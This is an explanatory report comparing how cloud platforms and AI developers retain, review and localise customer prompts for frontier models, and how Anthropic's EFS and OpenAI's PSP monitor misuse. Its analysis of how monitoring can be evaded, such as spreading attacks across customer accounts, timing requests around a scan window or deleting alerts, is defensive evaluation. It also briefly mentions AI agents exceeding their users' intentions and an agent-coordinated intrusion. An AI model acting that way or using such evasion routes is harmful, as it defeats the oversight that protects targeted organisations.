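Before Fable 5, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (3 June 2026 edition) stated that Bedrock didn't store prompts or outputs, share them with model developers or let people review them. InfoQ credited that promise with getting Bedrock through procurement and legal review at many companies.

Six days later, AWS launched Fable 5 with `provider_data_share` as the only allowed mode. The June edition of AWS's *Data retention* said that prompts and completions "are shared with Anthropic" and kept for up to 30 days. In its launch post, AWS warned customers who opted in that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

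Anthropic, however, said in a support article that the retained Bedrock data was stored inside AWS. Securosis pointed out that both accounts could be true if the text was on Amazon's machines and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. Even then, customers would have to treat Anthropic as another company with access to their data and complete the required paperwork.

The terms changed during the summer. By 1 September, when AWS announced Fable 5.1, the required mode was `aws_review`, and Amazon's staff had taken over the human review. AWS now applies the same arrangement to Fable 5. Customers who chose `provider_data_share` in June can keep using the models without changing anything, but they would be wise to switch, because the old setting still permits AWS to share data with developers if it ever resumes doing so.

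AWS describes the scope of human review in two ways. The current edition of *Data retention* allows AWS to review text from "any request" to a Fable model. The November edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says humans may review only traffic that a classifier has flagged. The narrower scope is probably the normal practice, but the customer has consented to the broader one.

The new arrangement may make some misuse harder to detect. Anthropic wants to compare requests across accounts, but it doesn't receive the text that AWS stores. If an attacker splits a task between Bedrock and Anthropic's own platform, each company holds only part of the evidence. The June edition of AWS's abuse page allowed AWS to share classifier metrics with developers, which might have helped connect the evidence, but the November edition omits this.

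Who handles the retained data also depends on which product the customer uses. AWS sells both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data itself, under the same controls as on its own developer platform.

### Did Anthropic receive any Bedrock data?

It is unclear whether AWS ever sent Anthropic any customer's text. AWS now writes that sharing with model developers is "not supported today", but neither company appears to have said publicly whether any text was shared in June, July or August.

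The launch terms are the main evidence that customer data left AWS. Under those terms, data would be shared, and customers could not use Fable 5 without agreeing to this. However, Anthropic stated that the data stayed in AWS, and AWS's general documentation also suggests this. A reply on AWS's community forum, under a question headed *Amazon Bedrock*, quotes the documentation as saying that model developers cannot access the accounts in which AWS runs their models, or customers' prompts there. But that documentation describes Bedrock's usual design, and the launch terms for Fable 5 were an explicit exception to it.

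Any sharing would have taken place within a fairly short time, either between 9 and 12 June or between 1 July and the switch to `aws_review`, which had happened by 1 September. AWS withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, after three days, because of a US export control directive. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) dates the model's return to 1 July. The forum reply, apparently from July, still shows `provider_data_share` as the only allowed mode.

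A customer who used Fable 5 in either period should ask AWS for a written answer. Under a 30-day limit, ordinary copies would have expired by the end of September, though some flagged text could have been kept longer under Anthropic's exceptions.

### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

AWS keeps less of the text that customers send to OpenAI's models. For every OpenAI model on Bedrock except the 20B and 120B versions of gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard, it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and runs automated abuse checks on it. AWS doesn't share the retained text with OpenAI, and its terms for these models don't mention human review.

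These customers don't have to choose `aws_review`, which AWS currently requires only for the Fable models. Eligible customers can ask for full ZDR through their AWS account team. When AWS keeps only flagged text, it can't go back to requests its classifiers missed.

### Google Cloud's Advanced AI Safety Addendum

Google Cloud obtains consent through a contract, the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. Someone with authority to bind the organisation must accept it in the online console before the customer can switch on any model from the Advanced AI list. Acceptance covers one project and lasts as long as the project does, though the customer can stop using the models at any time. The person accepting also needs a particular permission, which Google includes in its platform administrator role. A company can block consent centrally by withholding that permission or disabling the models.

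Once the customer has accepted, Google logs every prompt and response and may store them outside the customer's account. Google Cloud's documentation gives a retention limit of 30 days, but the addendum allows 60. The addendum prevails over other terms if they conflict, so a cautious customer would plan for 60 days even if Google normally deletes the text after 30.

For its ordinary models, Google logs only suspicious prompts, and by default it exempts large customers with a negotiated master agreement. The addendum applies "regardless of any previous elections or permissions", so those customers can't rely on the exemption when they use Advanced AI.

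Google's staff may read flagged prompts, and both Google and the model's developer run automated checks on the logs. For Claude Fable 5, Google Cloud's setup instructions also require customers to turn on sharing of prompts and responses with Anthropic in each location where they use the model. But Anthropic writes that retained data "stays in GCP", meaning Google's cloud. This disagreement is much the same as the one in AWS's June terms and may have the same explanation, that Anthropic reads the data where Google stores it. Google states the sharing requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but doesn't say whether it extends to their successors.

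Customers can opt out only with the approval of the model's developer. For OpenAI's flagship models, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes the procedure. The customer gives its Google account team a list of projects, the team forwards the request to OpenAI, and Google applies the opt-out within 24 hours of approval. Those projects then no longer need the addendum. A customer's existing zero data retention approval from OpenAI doesn't carry over to Google Cloud.

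By default, Google Cloud keeps every prompt and response from OpenAI's flagship models, while AWS keeps only what its classifiers flag from OpenAI's models on Bedrock. Since OpenAI is the developer in both cases, the difference must come from the cloud companies' own choices or from their separate agreements with OpenAI.

In the addendum, Google promises customers 30 days' notice before it adds a generally available feature to the Advanced AI list. Bedrock's modes lack this protection. Securosis complained in June that AWS's documentation didn't explain how customers would learn that the retention policy had changed for a model they already used.

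### Microsoft Foundry's separate subscription

On Foundry, Microsoft leaves retention largely to Anthropic. According to a May answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation and help site, Microsoft provides the platform and billing, while Anthropic's policies govern how long it keeps data. Microsoft's zero-retention guarantees for OpenAI models don't extend to Claude. Virtualization Review's *As Fable Mythos Flounder from Feds Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic was still the data processor, which handles the text on the customer's behalf, even though the model ran in Microsoft's cloud. Customers with sensitive workloads could use zero data retention (ZDR) with Claude there, but not with the Covered Models under the standard terms.

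Anthropic applies the retention rule to a whole Azure subscription, the container in which a customer groups its Microsoft cloud resources for billing and access. A customer with ZDR has to create a separate subscription for Covered Models. The wording in Anthropic's list of Covered Models is stricter and rules out ZDR in any subscription where such a model "can be accessed". Taken literally, this means that a company that makes Fable 5.2 available in its main subscription loses ZDR for Opus 4.8 there too, even if nobody sends Fable a prompt. On Bedrock, both models can share a project without AWS storing any of the Opus traffic.

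Microsoft itself doesn't appear to have published the subscription rule. Its launch post for Fable 5 describes safeguards and prices but mentions neither retention nor subscriptions. A vendor's blog post, *Claude Fable 5's 30-Day Retention* (2026), summarises Microsoft's privacy documentation: Anthropic is the data processor, and customers accept Anthropic's terms when they deploy Claude. The post describes using a dedicated subscription as common practice among companies with ZDR but doesn't attribute the rule to Microsoft. Customers should therefore treat Anthropic's page as the source of the rule and confirm it with both companies before moving any work.

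In its own online services, Microsoft disables preview models by default if the developer retains data, and it names Fable 5 as an example.

### The platforms compared

The table gives the standard terms, leaving aside the temporary ZDR exception for eligible Fable customers.

| Platform and models | Default | What the company keeps | Who may read it | How a customer consents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
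| Bedrock, Claude Fable | Blocked | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | AWS staff, normally after a flag | Sets `aws_review` for an account or project |
| Bedrock, OpenAI models except the gpt-oss family | No special mode needed | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Terms mention only automated checks | No separate step; eligible customers can request ZDR |
| Google Cloud, Advanced AI | Blocked | All prompts and responses, for up to 30 days in the documentation or 60 in the contract | Google staff after a flag; Anthropic also has access for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Accepts the addendum for each project; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also require sharing with Anthropic |
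| Microsoft Foundry, Claude Fable | Unavailable in subscriptions with ZDR | All prompts and outputs, for 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Accepts Anthropic's terms and uses a subscription without ZDR |

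## Can misuse be monitored without the provider holding the data?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a system to spot misuse across many requests while the customer keeps the text. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. In both, software, not the provider's staff, reads the stored conversations. This should work well for an honest customer with a competent security team. It's less promising against a dishonest customer or an attacker who spreads work over several customers' accounts. Outsiders can't yet confirm that either system works as its maker describes.

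### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

A customer gives EFS storage in the customer's own cloud account. The customer sets the access rules, keeps the audit log and encrypts the contents with its own keys. Each time Claude answers a prompt, EFS writes an encrypted record to that storage. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the record may include the prompt, the reply and the model's reasoning. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer.

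Customers must still keep prompts and responses from the Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, Metz reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Under EFS, "zero data retention" therefore means that the provider keeps nothing, though the customer does. That helps a company that objects to another firm holding its data, but does much less for one that wanted no record at all.

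Monitoring software reviews the stored records for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. It also looks for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database. Anthropic describes the analysis as covering a "rolling window" of traffic, so the oldest requests drop out as new ones arrive. *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't given the window's length, which determines how far apart an attacker would need to space requests to escape notice. The 30-day storage rule suggests the window is at most 30 days. Metz also mentions occasional "15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic.

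If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a short report called a Safety Case, which includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged conversations, but no prompts or replies. The customer's security team can feed these reports into the system it already uses for other alerts. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert, but can't open the conversations.

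It isn't clear how the customer's team reads those transcripts. Exame reports that EFS stores its records in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. The team might use the ID numbers to find the same conversations in the customer's own logs, or Anthropic might supply a tool for opening the records. A customer that keeps no logs should find out how this works before relying on the alerts.

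Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. A company that wants no Anthropic employee to read its text has to turn on fully automated review, even if it uses its own storage. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and moving data.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring software and keeps the data in its own environment. On every platform, Anthropic promises not to use the content to train models or classifiers, a point the default Covered Model terms leave open.

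### The temporary exception and the rollout

While they wait for EFS, eligible organisations can use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR. Anthropic publishes no test for eligibility, but says EFS is for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data. It says that it or the cloud provider will contact organisations that qualify for the interim offer. Others can ask to be considered.

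The exception covers a customer's "own internal business applications". A bank could use it for a coding assistant for its engineers, but presumably not for a chatbot that serves account holders. Some companies that build software products on Claude may extend the exception to their eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. The exception does not cover the Mythos models. It has no published end date, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it at any time, including in response to misuse.

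Customers on the exception get less monitoring than customers on either the default terms or EFS. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still screen each of their requests, but nobody has to keep the text that would reveal a pattern of misuse across requests. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic called 30-day retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", but within weeks it exempted selected customers from any retention requirement.

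Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS to eligible customers on 23 November, after private tests by the investment firm Bridgewater, the software company Salesforce and the payments company Stripe. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) lists the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud as supported platforms, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. The September announcement had also promised support for Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, which aren't on that list. Anthropic says on its access request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that it aims for broad availability "this fall" and that applying doesn't guarantee a place.

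The beta also doesn't cover everything within a single account. On the Claude Platform, it covers requests through the Messages API, the standard interface for sending prompts to Claude, but it doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents. A company could move its chat traffic to EFS and still have contracts on Anthropic's servers because an engineer uploaded them through the files interface.

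### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Anthropic ended ZDR by default for its best models. OpenAI instead offers PSP as a way to keep providing ZDR as its best models become more dangerous. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI's August preview, says that under ZDR a customer's text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. The preview also describes an option, then in development, to hold the text on OpenAI's own machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

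In both versions, automated systems analyze related interactions together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

When the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use them to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't read the conversation. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can investigate in its own systems and choose what evidence to send in an appeal.

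The one exception is an image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps it for manual review, even under ZDR, because US law requires the company to report such material. The scheme does not cover consumer plans. ZDR never applied to them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer documentation now lists "ZDR with PSP" as a setting and refers to the white paper and a setup guide. Customers who choose the setting must provide their own storage and meet further technical and operational requirements.

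### When OpenAI can withdraw ZDR

OpenAI wrote in August that it had designed PSP "so we can continue to offer ZDR". But in its documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers if it gives them advance written notice. The same applies to Modified Abuse Monitoring, a lighter setting that keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but lets other features store it. A customer who loses either setting for a model moves to one of two fallbacks.

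| Setting | When it applies | What OpenAI keeps for abuse checks | Whether staff may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | The customer has approval and provides its own storage | No prompts or responses | No |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI has made the model ineligible for ZDR for this customer | Prompts and responses, in encrypted logs on systems that OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it |
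| Safety Retention | OpenAI has made the model ineligible because this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity" | Text that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes |

(The exception for images applies throughout.)

Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", can cover far more text than Safety Retention, but normally only software reads that text. The documentation gives no condition for imposing it beyond written notice. OpenAI might plausibly use it for a customer who wants an advanced model but hasn't set up the storage that ZDR with PSP needs. Safety Retention seems more suited to investigations, since it requires a reason and lets people read the text, but covers only flagged traffic.

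OpenAI describes the scope of Private Retention in two ways. The general definition includes customer content in the logs, with no limit on which content. The entry for the Decisions API, a newer interface, lists only flagged content and "a sample of requests", and states that the main Responses API follows the same policy. Logging only a sample is better for privacy but worse for catching a slow attack, since most of the attack's innocent-looking pieces may fall outside the sample.

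These reservations are narrower than Anthropic's June rule, but they make OpenAI's promise conditional. A company whose product depends on ZDR would need a contract that limits OpenAI's right to withdraw it, or at least guarantees enough notice to move to another model.

### One attack over 50 sessions

Suppose someone at a manufacturer uses the company's account to prepare a break-in at a supplier. Over 20 days, they hold 50 sessions with a model. In some they ask about flaws in the supplier's remote-access software, in others they ask for login scripts, and in the last few they ask which actions security tools record. The real-time classifiers allow all 50 sessions. Assume that the monitoring software is equally good in every design and links the sessions on day 20.

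| | Anthropic's default retention | EFS with fully automated review | ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the 50 transcripts are | Anthropic's systems | The manufacturer's cloud account | The manufacturer's own infrastructure |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The manufacturer; Anthropic gets a version without the text | The manufacturer; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| Who can check it against the text | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The manufacturer's security team | The manufacturer's security team |
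| Who can stop the user | Anthropic or, once it knows, the manufacturer | The manufacturer, and probably Anthropic | The manufacturer or OpenAI |

Anthropic says its enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic under the temporary ZDR exception. It would probably keep the power to suspend accounts under EFS, but it would be using that power without having read the conversations.

The two newer designs have an advantage when the user is a rogue employee, because the manufacturer knows who the person is, whether they have a legitimate reason to test that supplier's software, and what else they did that week. An Anthropic reviewer would have to guess most of this from the transcripts. Security firms also benefit, because their own managers can check a flagged session against the list of client projects.

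The manufacturer has to act on the alert, though. Help Net Security observed that under EFS the customer has to staff the alert queue. A large bank has people on duty all night, but a company with two security staff may not open a Safety Case until Monday, when the intruder may already have finished. Anthropic hasn't published a deadline for customers to respond, or said what it will do if they never reply.

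### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Now suppose the manufacturer's owners ordered the break-in. Under default retention, Anthropic's reviewers can read the 50 transcripts, close the account and keep the evidence. Under EFS and PSP, the most detailed alert goes to the people behind the attack. They learn from it that the software has detected the misuse, and they can tell the provider that the sessions were an authorised test.

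The provider must then choose between believing the customer and suspending the account based on a label alone. It could require the customer to share the transcripts before continuing service. An honest customer might agree to this, while a guilty one would refuse. Neither company describes such a rule in its launch announcement, and OpenAI presents sharing evidence as the customer's choice.

OpenAI could also move the customer to Safety Retention, but it has to give written notice first, so a guilty customer would know that staff might soon read flagged text. Moving the customer wouldn't recover the 50 transcripts, because OpenAI never kept them.

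A guilty customer might also tamper with the evidence, since it controls the storage. The protected format that Exame describes would make it harder to find and remove only the incriminating records, but the customer could still delete everything or withdraw the encryption key. The provider could cut off access to the model if records are missing, and a well-designed system would do so automatically.

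The main protection against this kind of customer is the eligibility check. Criminals are unlikely to pass as a large bank, and the risk is low while EFS has only a few vetted users. The risk will grow if Anthropic opens the system to thousands of smaller companies, because Anthropic can't know them as well.

### When someone has stolen the customer's credentials

The case is easier if a thief is using the manufacturer's API key (the password that software uses to call the model). The manufacturer is honest and wants to stop the attack, and it can cancel the key within minutes of seeing the alert. It can also tell quickly that none of its employees held the 50 sessions. EFS checks specifically for stolen credentials, and this may be the situation it suits best.

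A thief who has only a key for the model normally can't open the customer's cloud storage. But an intruder who has broken into the customer's network may also have an administrator's login, and could then delete Safety Cases before the security team sees them. Under default retention, that intruder would have to break into Anthropic as well. The alert sent to Anthropic or OpenAI matters here because the intruder can't erase it. If the customer doesn't respond to a serious alert, the provider should try another route, such as phoning a named contact.

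### Attacks spread over several customers

An attacker with stolen keys from five companies could run ten sessions through each. Default retention puts all 50 transcripts in the provider's systems, where software can compare them. Under EFS, they are stored in five cloud accounts, each with its own set of keys.

Misuse spread across several companies is harder to detect if each company's sessions are examined separately. As an invented example, suppose that 50 sessions are split evenly among five companies, that each session has an independent 20% chance of looking mildly suspicious, and that the software raises an alert when it finds five suspicious sessions. If it examines all 50 together, it has a 98% chance of raising an alert. If it examines each company's ten separately, the chance is about 3% per company and only 15% that it raises an alert for any of the five. Lowering the threshold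 would help, but it would also cause many more false alarms for everyone else.

The providers could recover some of this without collecting conversations. The monitoring software could send a numerical summary of each session, or a fingerprint of any attack code, to a central system that compares them across customers. Every such signal reveals something about the customer's work, and making it more useful for detection weakens the privacy claim. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the dangers PSP should address, but doesn't explain whether PSP can link traffic from different customers. Anthropic's original case for retention also relied on comparing accounts, and Anthropic didn't explain in its EFS announcement how this would work when the accounts belong to different companies.

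In September, Anthropic's threat intelligence report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Help Net Security cites the operation as the kind of attack that EFS should catch. EFS could catch it if it ran through one customer's account, but if it ran through many, each customer would see only a small part and the provider might see nothing.

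### What outsiders can verify

Customers do support EFS, but their support isn't independent. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important, and its announcement includes their praise. These companies are well placed to judge whether the storage arrangements fit their obligations, but they had little basis for judging detection in September, when the product hadn't yet shipped.

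Sanchit Vir Gogia, an outside analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS that PSP's architecture is entirely feasible but hard to verify (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). He added that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time, and that ZDR shifts the work of investigation to the customer rather than eliminating it. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner thought such designs could make it easier for regulated industries to adopt AI, depending on how the companies build them.

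*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, raises a more basic doubt. The provider's software has to decrypt and read encrypted text to scan it, so a promise that employees can't see the data is weaker than a promise that the provider's systems can't. The article also criticizes both companies because neither had disclosed its criteria for unsafe use or published an independent audit. Help Net Security and Metz mention no audit in their reports on the November beta.

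Some of this can be checked in principle. With confidential computing, a processor isolates a running program so that even the machine's operator can't look inside. Remote attestation lets the customer verify through the hardware which version of the program is running. A customer who had both, and a trusted reviewer's report on the code, would no longer have to take the provider's word for what the software sends out. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues for this kind of infrastructure in *Improving Safety with Privacy* and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among its challenges. Updates are a weak point because a reviewer's report covers only the version of the code that was reviewed.

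OpenAI is also running early tests of private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while the model processes them. That would address the privacy doubt more fully than PSP does, but the misuse checks would have to run inside the same sealed environment.

None of these techniques shows whether the monitoring catches attackers. To find out, somebody has to stage attacks and count the alerts. With the provider's agreement, a customer could run a small test in which its own security staff carry out 50 harmless-looking sessions with a hidden purpose and see whether a Safety Case arrives. An independent evaluator could repeat the test with several customers at once, which would also show how much either system misses when an attacker splits the work across customers.

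## Does a designation decide where the model runs and where the data is stored?

No, none of the designations that Anthropic and the cloud platforms use sets the country in which a model must process a request. AWS (2026) wrote in its announcement of Fable 5.1 that Covered Models carry "additional data retention, safety review, and access policies wherever they're offered", and location isn't one of those policies. Anthropic likewise describes its rules for these models as rules on data handling, privacy and access. Customers do face limits on location, but these come from the regions a company offers for a model, the prices it charges for them and possibly export controls.

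A designation means that some customers also need to know where their data is stored. When a customer uses Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, AWS keeps no text, so the customer only needs to know where the model runs. With a Fable model, AWS normally keeps a copy of the text in a data centre for up to 30 days, and a person may read it.

### Processing, storage and review

For a designated model, the question "Where is our data?" therefore has three answers: where the model processes the request, where the company stores the text afterwards, and where a reviewer reads it. A promise about one of these places doesn't cover the other two.

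Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, has a switch for US-only inference. It covers all of an organisation's use of the Claude apps, including background work such as titling conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*, the switch doesn't control where Anthropic stores data or where connected services such as Slack do their own processing.

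In Japan, by contrast, OpenAI lets customers store their content in the country but doesn't run its models there, so it may send prompts abroad for processing and store them abroad temporarily.

The reviewer's location is the hardest to find out. InfoQ reported that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a Bedrock customer could keep processing in Stockholm but had to accept human review by Anthropic. Choosing Stockholm did not determine where those reviewers worked.

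AWS now does the review itself "within the AWS boundary". That phrase refers to the company whose systems hold the text, not to a country, so an AWS employee in another country could presumably read text stored in Frankfurt without it leaving that boundary. A customer who cares which country the reviewer is in needs a separate promise in the contract.

### Anthropic's own platform

By default, Anthropic may send commercial customers' requests to selected countries in the US, Europe, Asia and Australia, according to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*. Developers can narrow this with two settings, which Anthropic's *Data residency* describes:

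| Setting | What it controls | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| `inference_geo` | Where the model processes a request | `us` or `global` |
| Workspace geo | Where Anthropic stores data, and where it does side tasks such as converting images and running code | `us` only |

A developer can set `inference_geo` to `us` or `global` on each request, or an administrator can set a default for a workspace and forbid the other value. If a workspace allows only `us`, the platform rejects a request for `global`. Neither the inference setting nor the storage setting has a European value, so a European customer's data is stored in the US, and the customer can either keep processing there or let it run anywhere. Anthropic doesn't mention the 30-day safety copies separately, so a customer should ask whether the storage setting covers them.

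US-only processing costs 10% more for Claude 4.6 and later models. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so the US-only price is $8.80.

`inference_geo` probably works with Covered Models, but Anthropic's documentation is ambiguous. It lists three older models that don't support the setting and marks "all other models" as supported, which would include the Fable models. But the same page ends with the words "Excludes Covered Models". They appear under a heading on data handling, just after a statement that the feature is eligible for ZDR and for use under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The exclusion most likely applies to those two assurances, not to the location setting itself. A developer can easily check, because each reply includes a field that shows where inference ran.

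### Amazon Bedrock

AWS divides its cloud into Regions, each a group of data centres in one area, such as Frankfurt or Ohio. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three ways to route a request. In-Region processing stays in the Region the customer names. A geographic profile may use any of several Regions within an area such as the EU, and the Global profile may use any supported commercial Region worldwide.

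AWS stores retained text in the Region that processed the request, so a customer who controls where requests are processed also controls where the text is stored. Customers who use the Global profile don't control either location.

European customers who want a Fable model can currently use only the Global profile. The table compares this with the options for two models that aren't on Anthropic's list.

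| Model and date | Pinned to one European Region | EU geographic profile | Global profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Stockholm | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5, late July and November | No | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, November | No | No | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, November | London | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, November | No | Yes | Yes |

The June row shows that the designation does not keep Fable out of the EU profile, although November alone could suggest that it does. Fable 5 was already a Covered Model at launch, when AWS offered both an EU profile and processing in Stockholm alone. By 26 July AWS had removed both options, though the designation hadn't changed.

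AWS gives no reason for the removal. It came within weeks of the export-control directive that took Fable 5 off Bedrock on 12 June, so the two may be connected. A shortage of suitable machines in Europe would also explain it. Classmethod tested the model successfully when it returned on 1 July, but used the US profile, so the test doesn't show whether the European profile returned too. If an export rule confined the model to American data centres, the Global profile would send every request there. AWS's data sheets for the Fable models list the destinations for the US profile but not for the Global one.

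Some models without a designation also lack location options. From Tokyo, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have a geographic option, while Sonnet 5.5 has only Global. A designated model can also be confined to one Region. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists in-Region processing in the western Region of GovCloud, the company's separate cloud for US government work. This suggests that AWS chooses locations model by model for commercial and technical reasons.

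A profile's name can also be misleading about where a request runs. A request that a Canadian customer sends through the US profile may run in Canada or in any of three American Regions, and AWS would keep the copy in the Region where the request ran.

Amazon recommended the Anthropic-run Claude Platform on AWS for Fable 5 only "when regional data residency isn't required", and Bedrock for customers who need regional residency. That advice stopped being useful to European customers of the Fable models once the European options were no longer available.

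### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google Cloud has similar choices under other names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, a global endpoint sends requests to any region with spare capacity, a multi-region endpoint keeps them within the US or the EU, and a regional endpoint keeps them in one named region. Multi-region and regional endpoints cost 10% more than global ones.

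Regional endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier. This excludes every Fable model, but it also excludes Opus 5.5, so the cut-off depends on the model's age, not its designation. The EU multi-region endpoint is the most restrictive European option for newer Claude models. Google Cloud lists quotas for Fable 5 under two multi-region headings and one global heading, which suggests that the model is available on the EU endpoint. Customers should confirm this in Google's model catalogue before designing a system around it.

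Confining processing to the EU does not determine where the data is stored or where it is read. Anthropic's description of the endpoints covers where requests go and leaves data retention to Google's terms. Because Google requires customers to share Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic, a request processed only in the EU may be read elsewhere.

Google Cloud offers a Google-managed version of Claude and a separate one with nearly the same name, "Claude Models on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed)". The Anthropic-managed version uses the location pricing of Anthropic's own platform, where the choices are `us` and `global`. A firm that wants EU processing should therefore look to the Google-managed version.

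Anthropic's documentation mentions one location-bound option on Microsoft Foundry, a deployment type called US Data Zone Standard, at the same 10% premium. It applies to Claude deployments hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Foundry also has an Anthropic-hosted version of Claude, which Goel says is the one with the fast mode of Fable 5.2. It isn't clear whether a customer can put a Fable model in the US data zone, and Anthropic's page describes no European equivalent. The separate subscription that ZDR customers need for Covered Models concerns account settings and doesn't fix a location.

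### OpenAI

OpenAI stores customer content in ten regions but runs models in only three: the US, Europe (the European Economic Area and Switzerland) and the United Arab Emirates, where it supports only a few models. Customers in Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea can have their content stored locally but not processed locally. Regional endpoints cost 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

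GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, is on Google Cloud's Advanced AI list. On OpenAI's own platform, its location options depend on the speed the customer pays for. Ultrafast mode works with US residency or global processing. Neither ultrafast nor fast mode is available with European residency.

It is less clear whether Astra supports EU data residency at standard speed. OpenAI lists Astra among the models eligible for data residency and excludes only its faster modes in Europe, which would be odd if Astra were unavailable there altogether. But OpenAI's list of models that support EU residency at standard speed includes GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and leaves out Astra. The omission may be an oversight. Until OpenAI clarifies it, a European firm shouldn't assume that Astra will process its requests in Europe at any speed.

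OpenAI also ties data location to retention settings. Outside the US, a customer must be approved for a reduced-retention setting and sign a contract amendment before using data residency. For Europe, OpenAI accepts ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or either of the fallback settings it may impose when it withdraws those two. For the other non-US regions, it lists only ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring. On a literal reading of these terms, a customer in Tokyo that lost ZDR for a model could also lose local storage, while one in Berlin would keep its European region.

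The residency promise covers customer content and the infrastructure that handles it, but not account details, usage statistics, other system data or the location of any human reviewers.

### A German firm and a designated model

An engineering firm in Munich wants to check a technical specification with Claude Fable 5.1. It uses Bedrock on standard terms and sends its requests to Frankfurt. Like any Fable customer on those terms, it must first permit AWS review, which it does in its Frankfurt settings. Only the Global profile is available in Frankfurt.

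Suppose the requests enter AWS's network in Frankfurt and Bedrock routes the first one to Ohio. The model processes the specification there, and the answer comes back to Munich. AWS keeps both in Ohio for up to 30 days and runs automated abuse checks on them. If a classifier flags the text, an AWS employee may read it, and AWS doesn't specify in which country. The next request may go to another Region, and its copy would stay there. A firm that sends 500 requests a day could have 15,000 prompts and their answers in storage at once, spread over several countries.

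The firm's lawyers then ask for an endpoint pinned to a single Region. Bedrock has no such endpoint in Europe for a Fable model. The closest match is the older Fable 5 in Northern Virginia, which AWS offers in-Region on the bedrock-mantle endpoint. The firm would know exactly where its text was, but all of it would be in the US. Whether European data-protection law allows that is a separate question.

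| Route | Processing | Stored copy | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 from Frankfurt, Global profile | Any supported commercial Region | The Region that processed the request | AWS staff, country not specified |
| Fable 5 pinned to Northern Virginia | Northern Virginia | Northern Virginia | AWS staff, country not specified |
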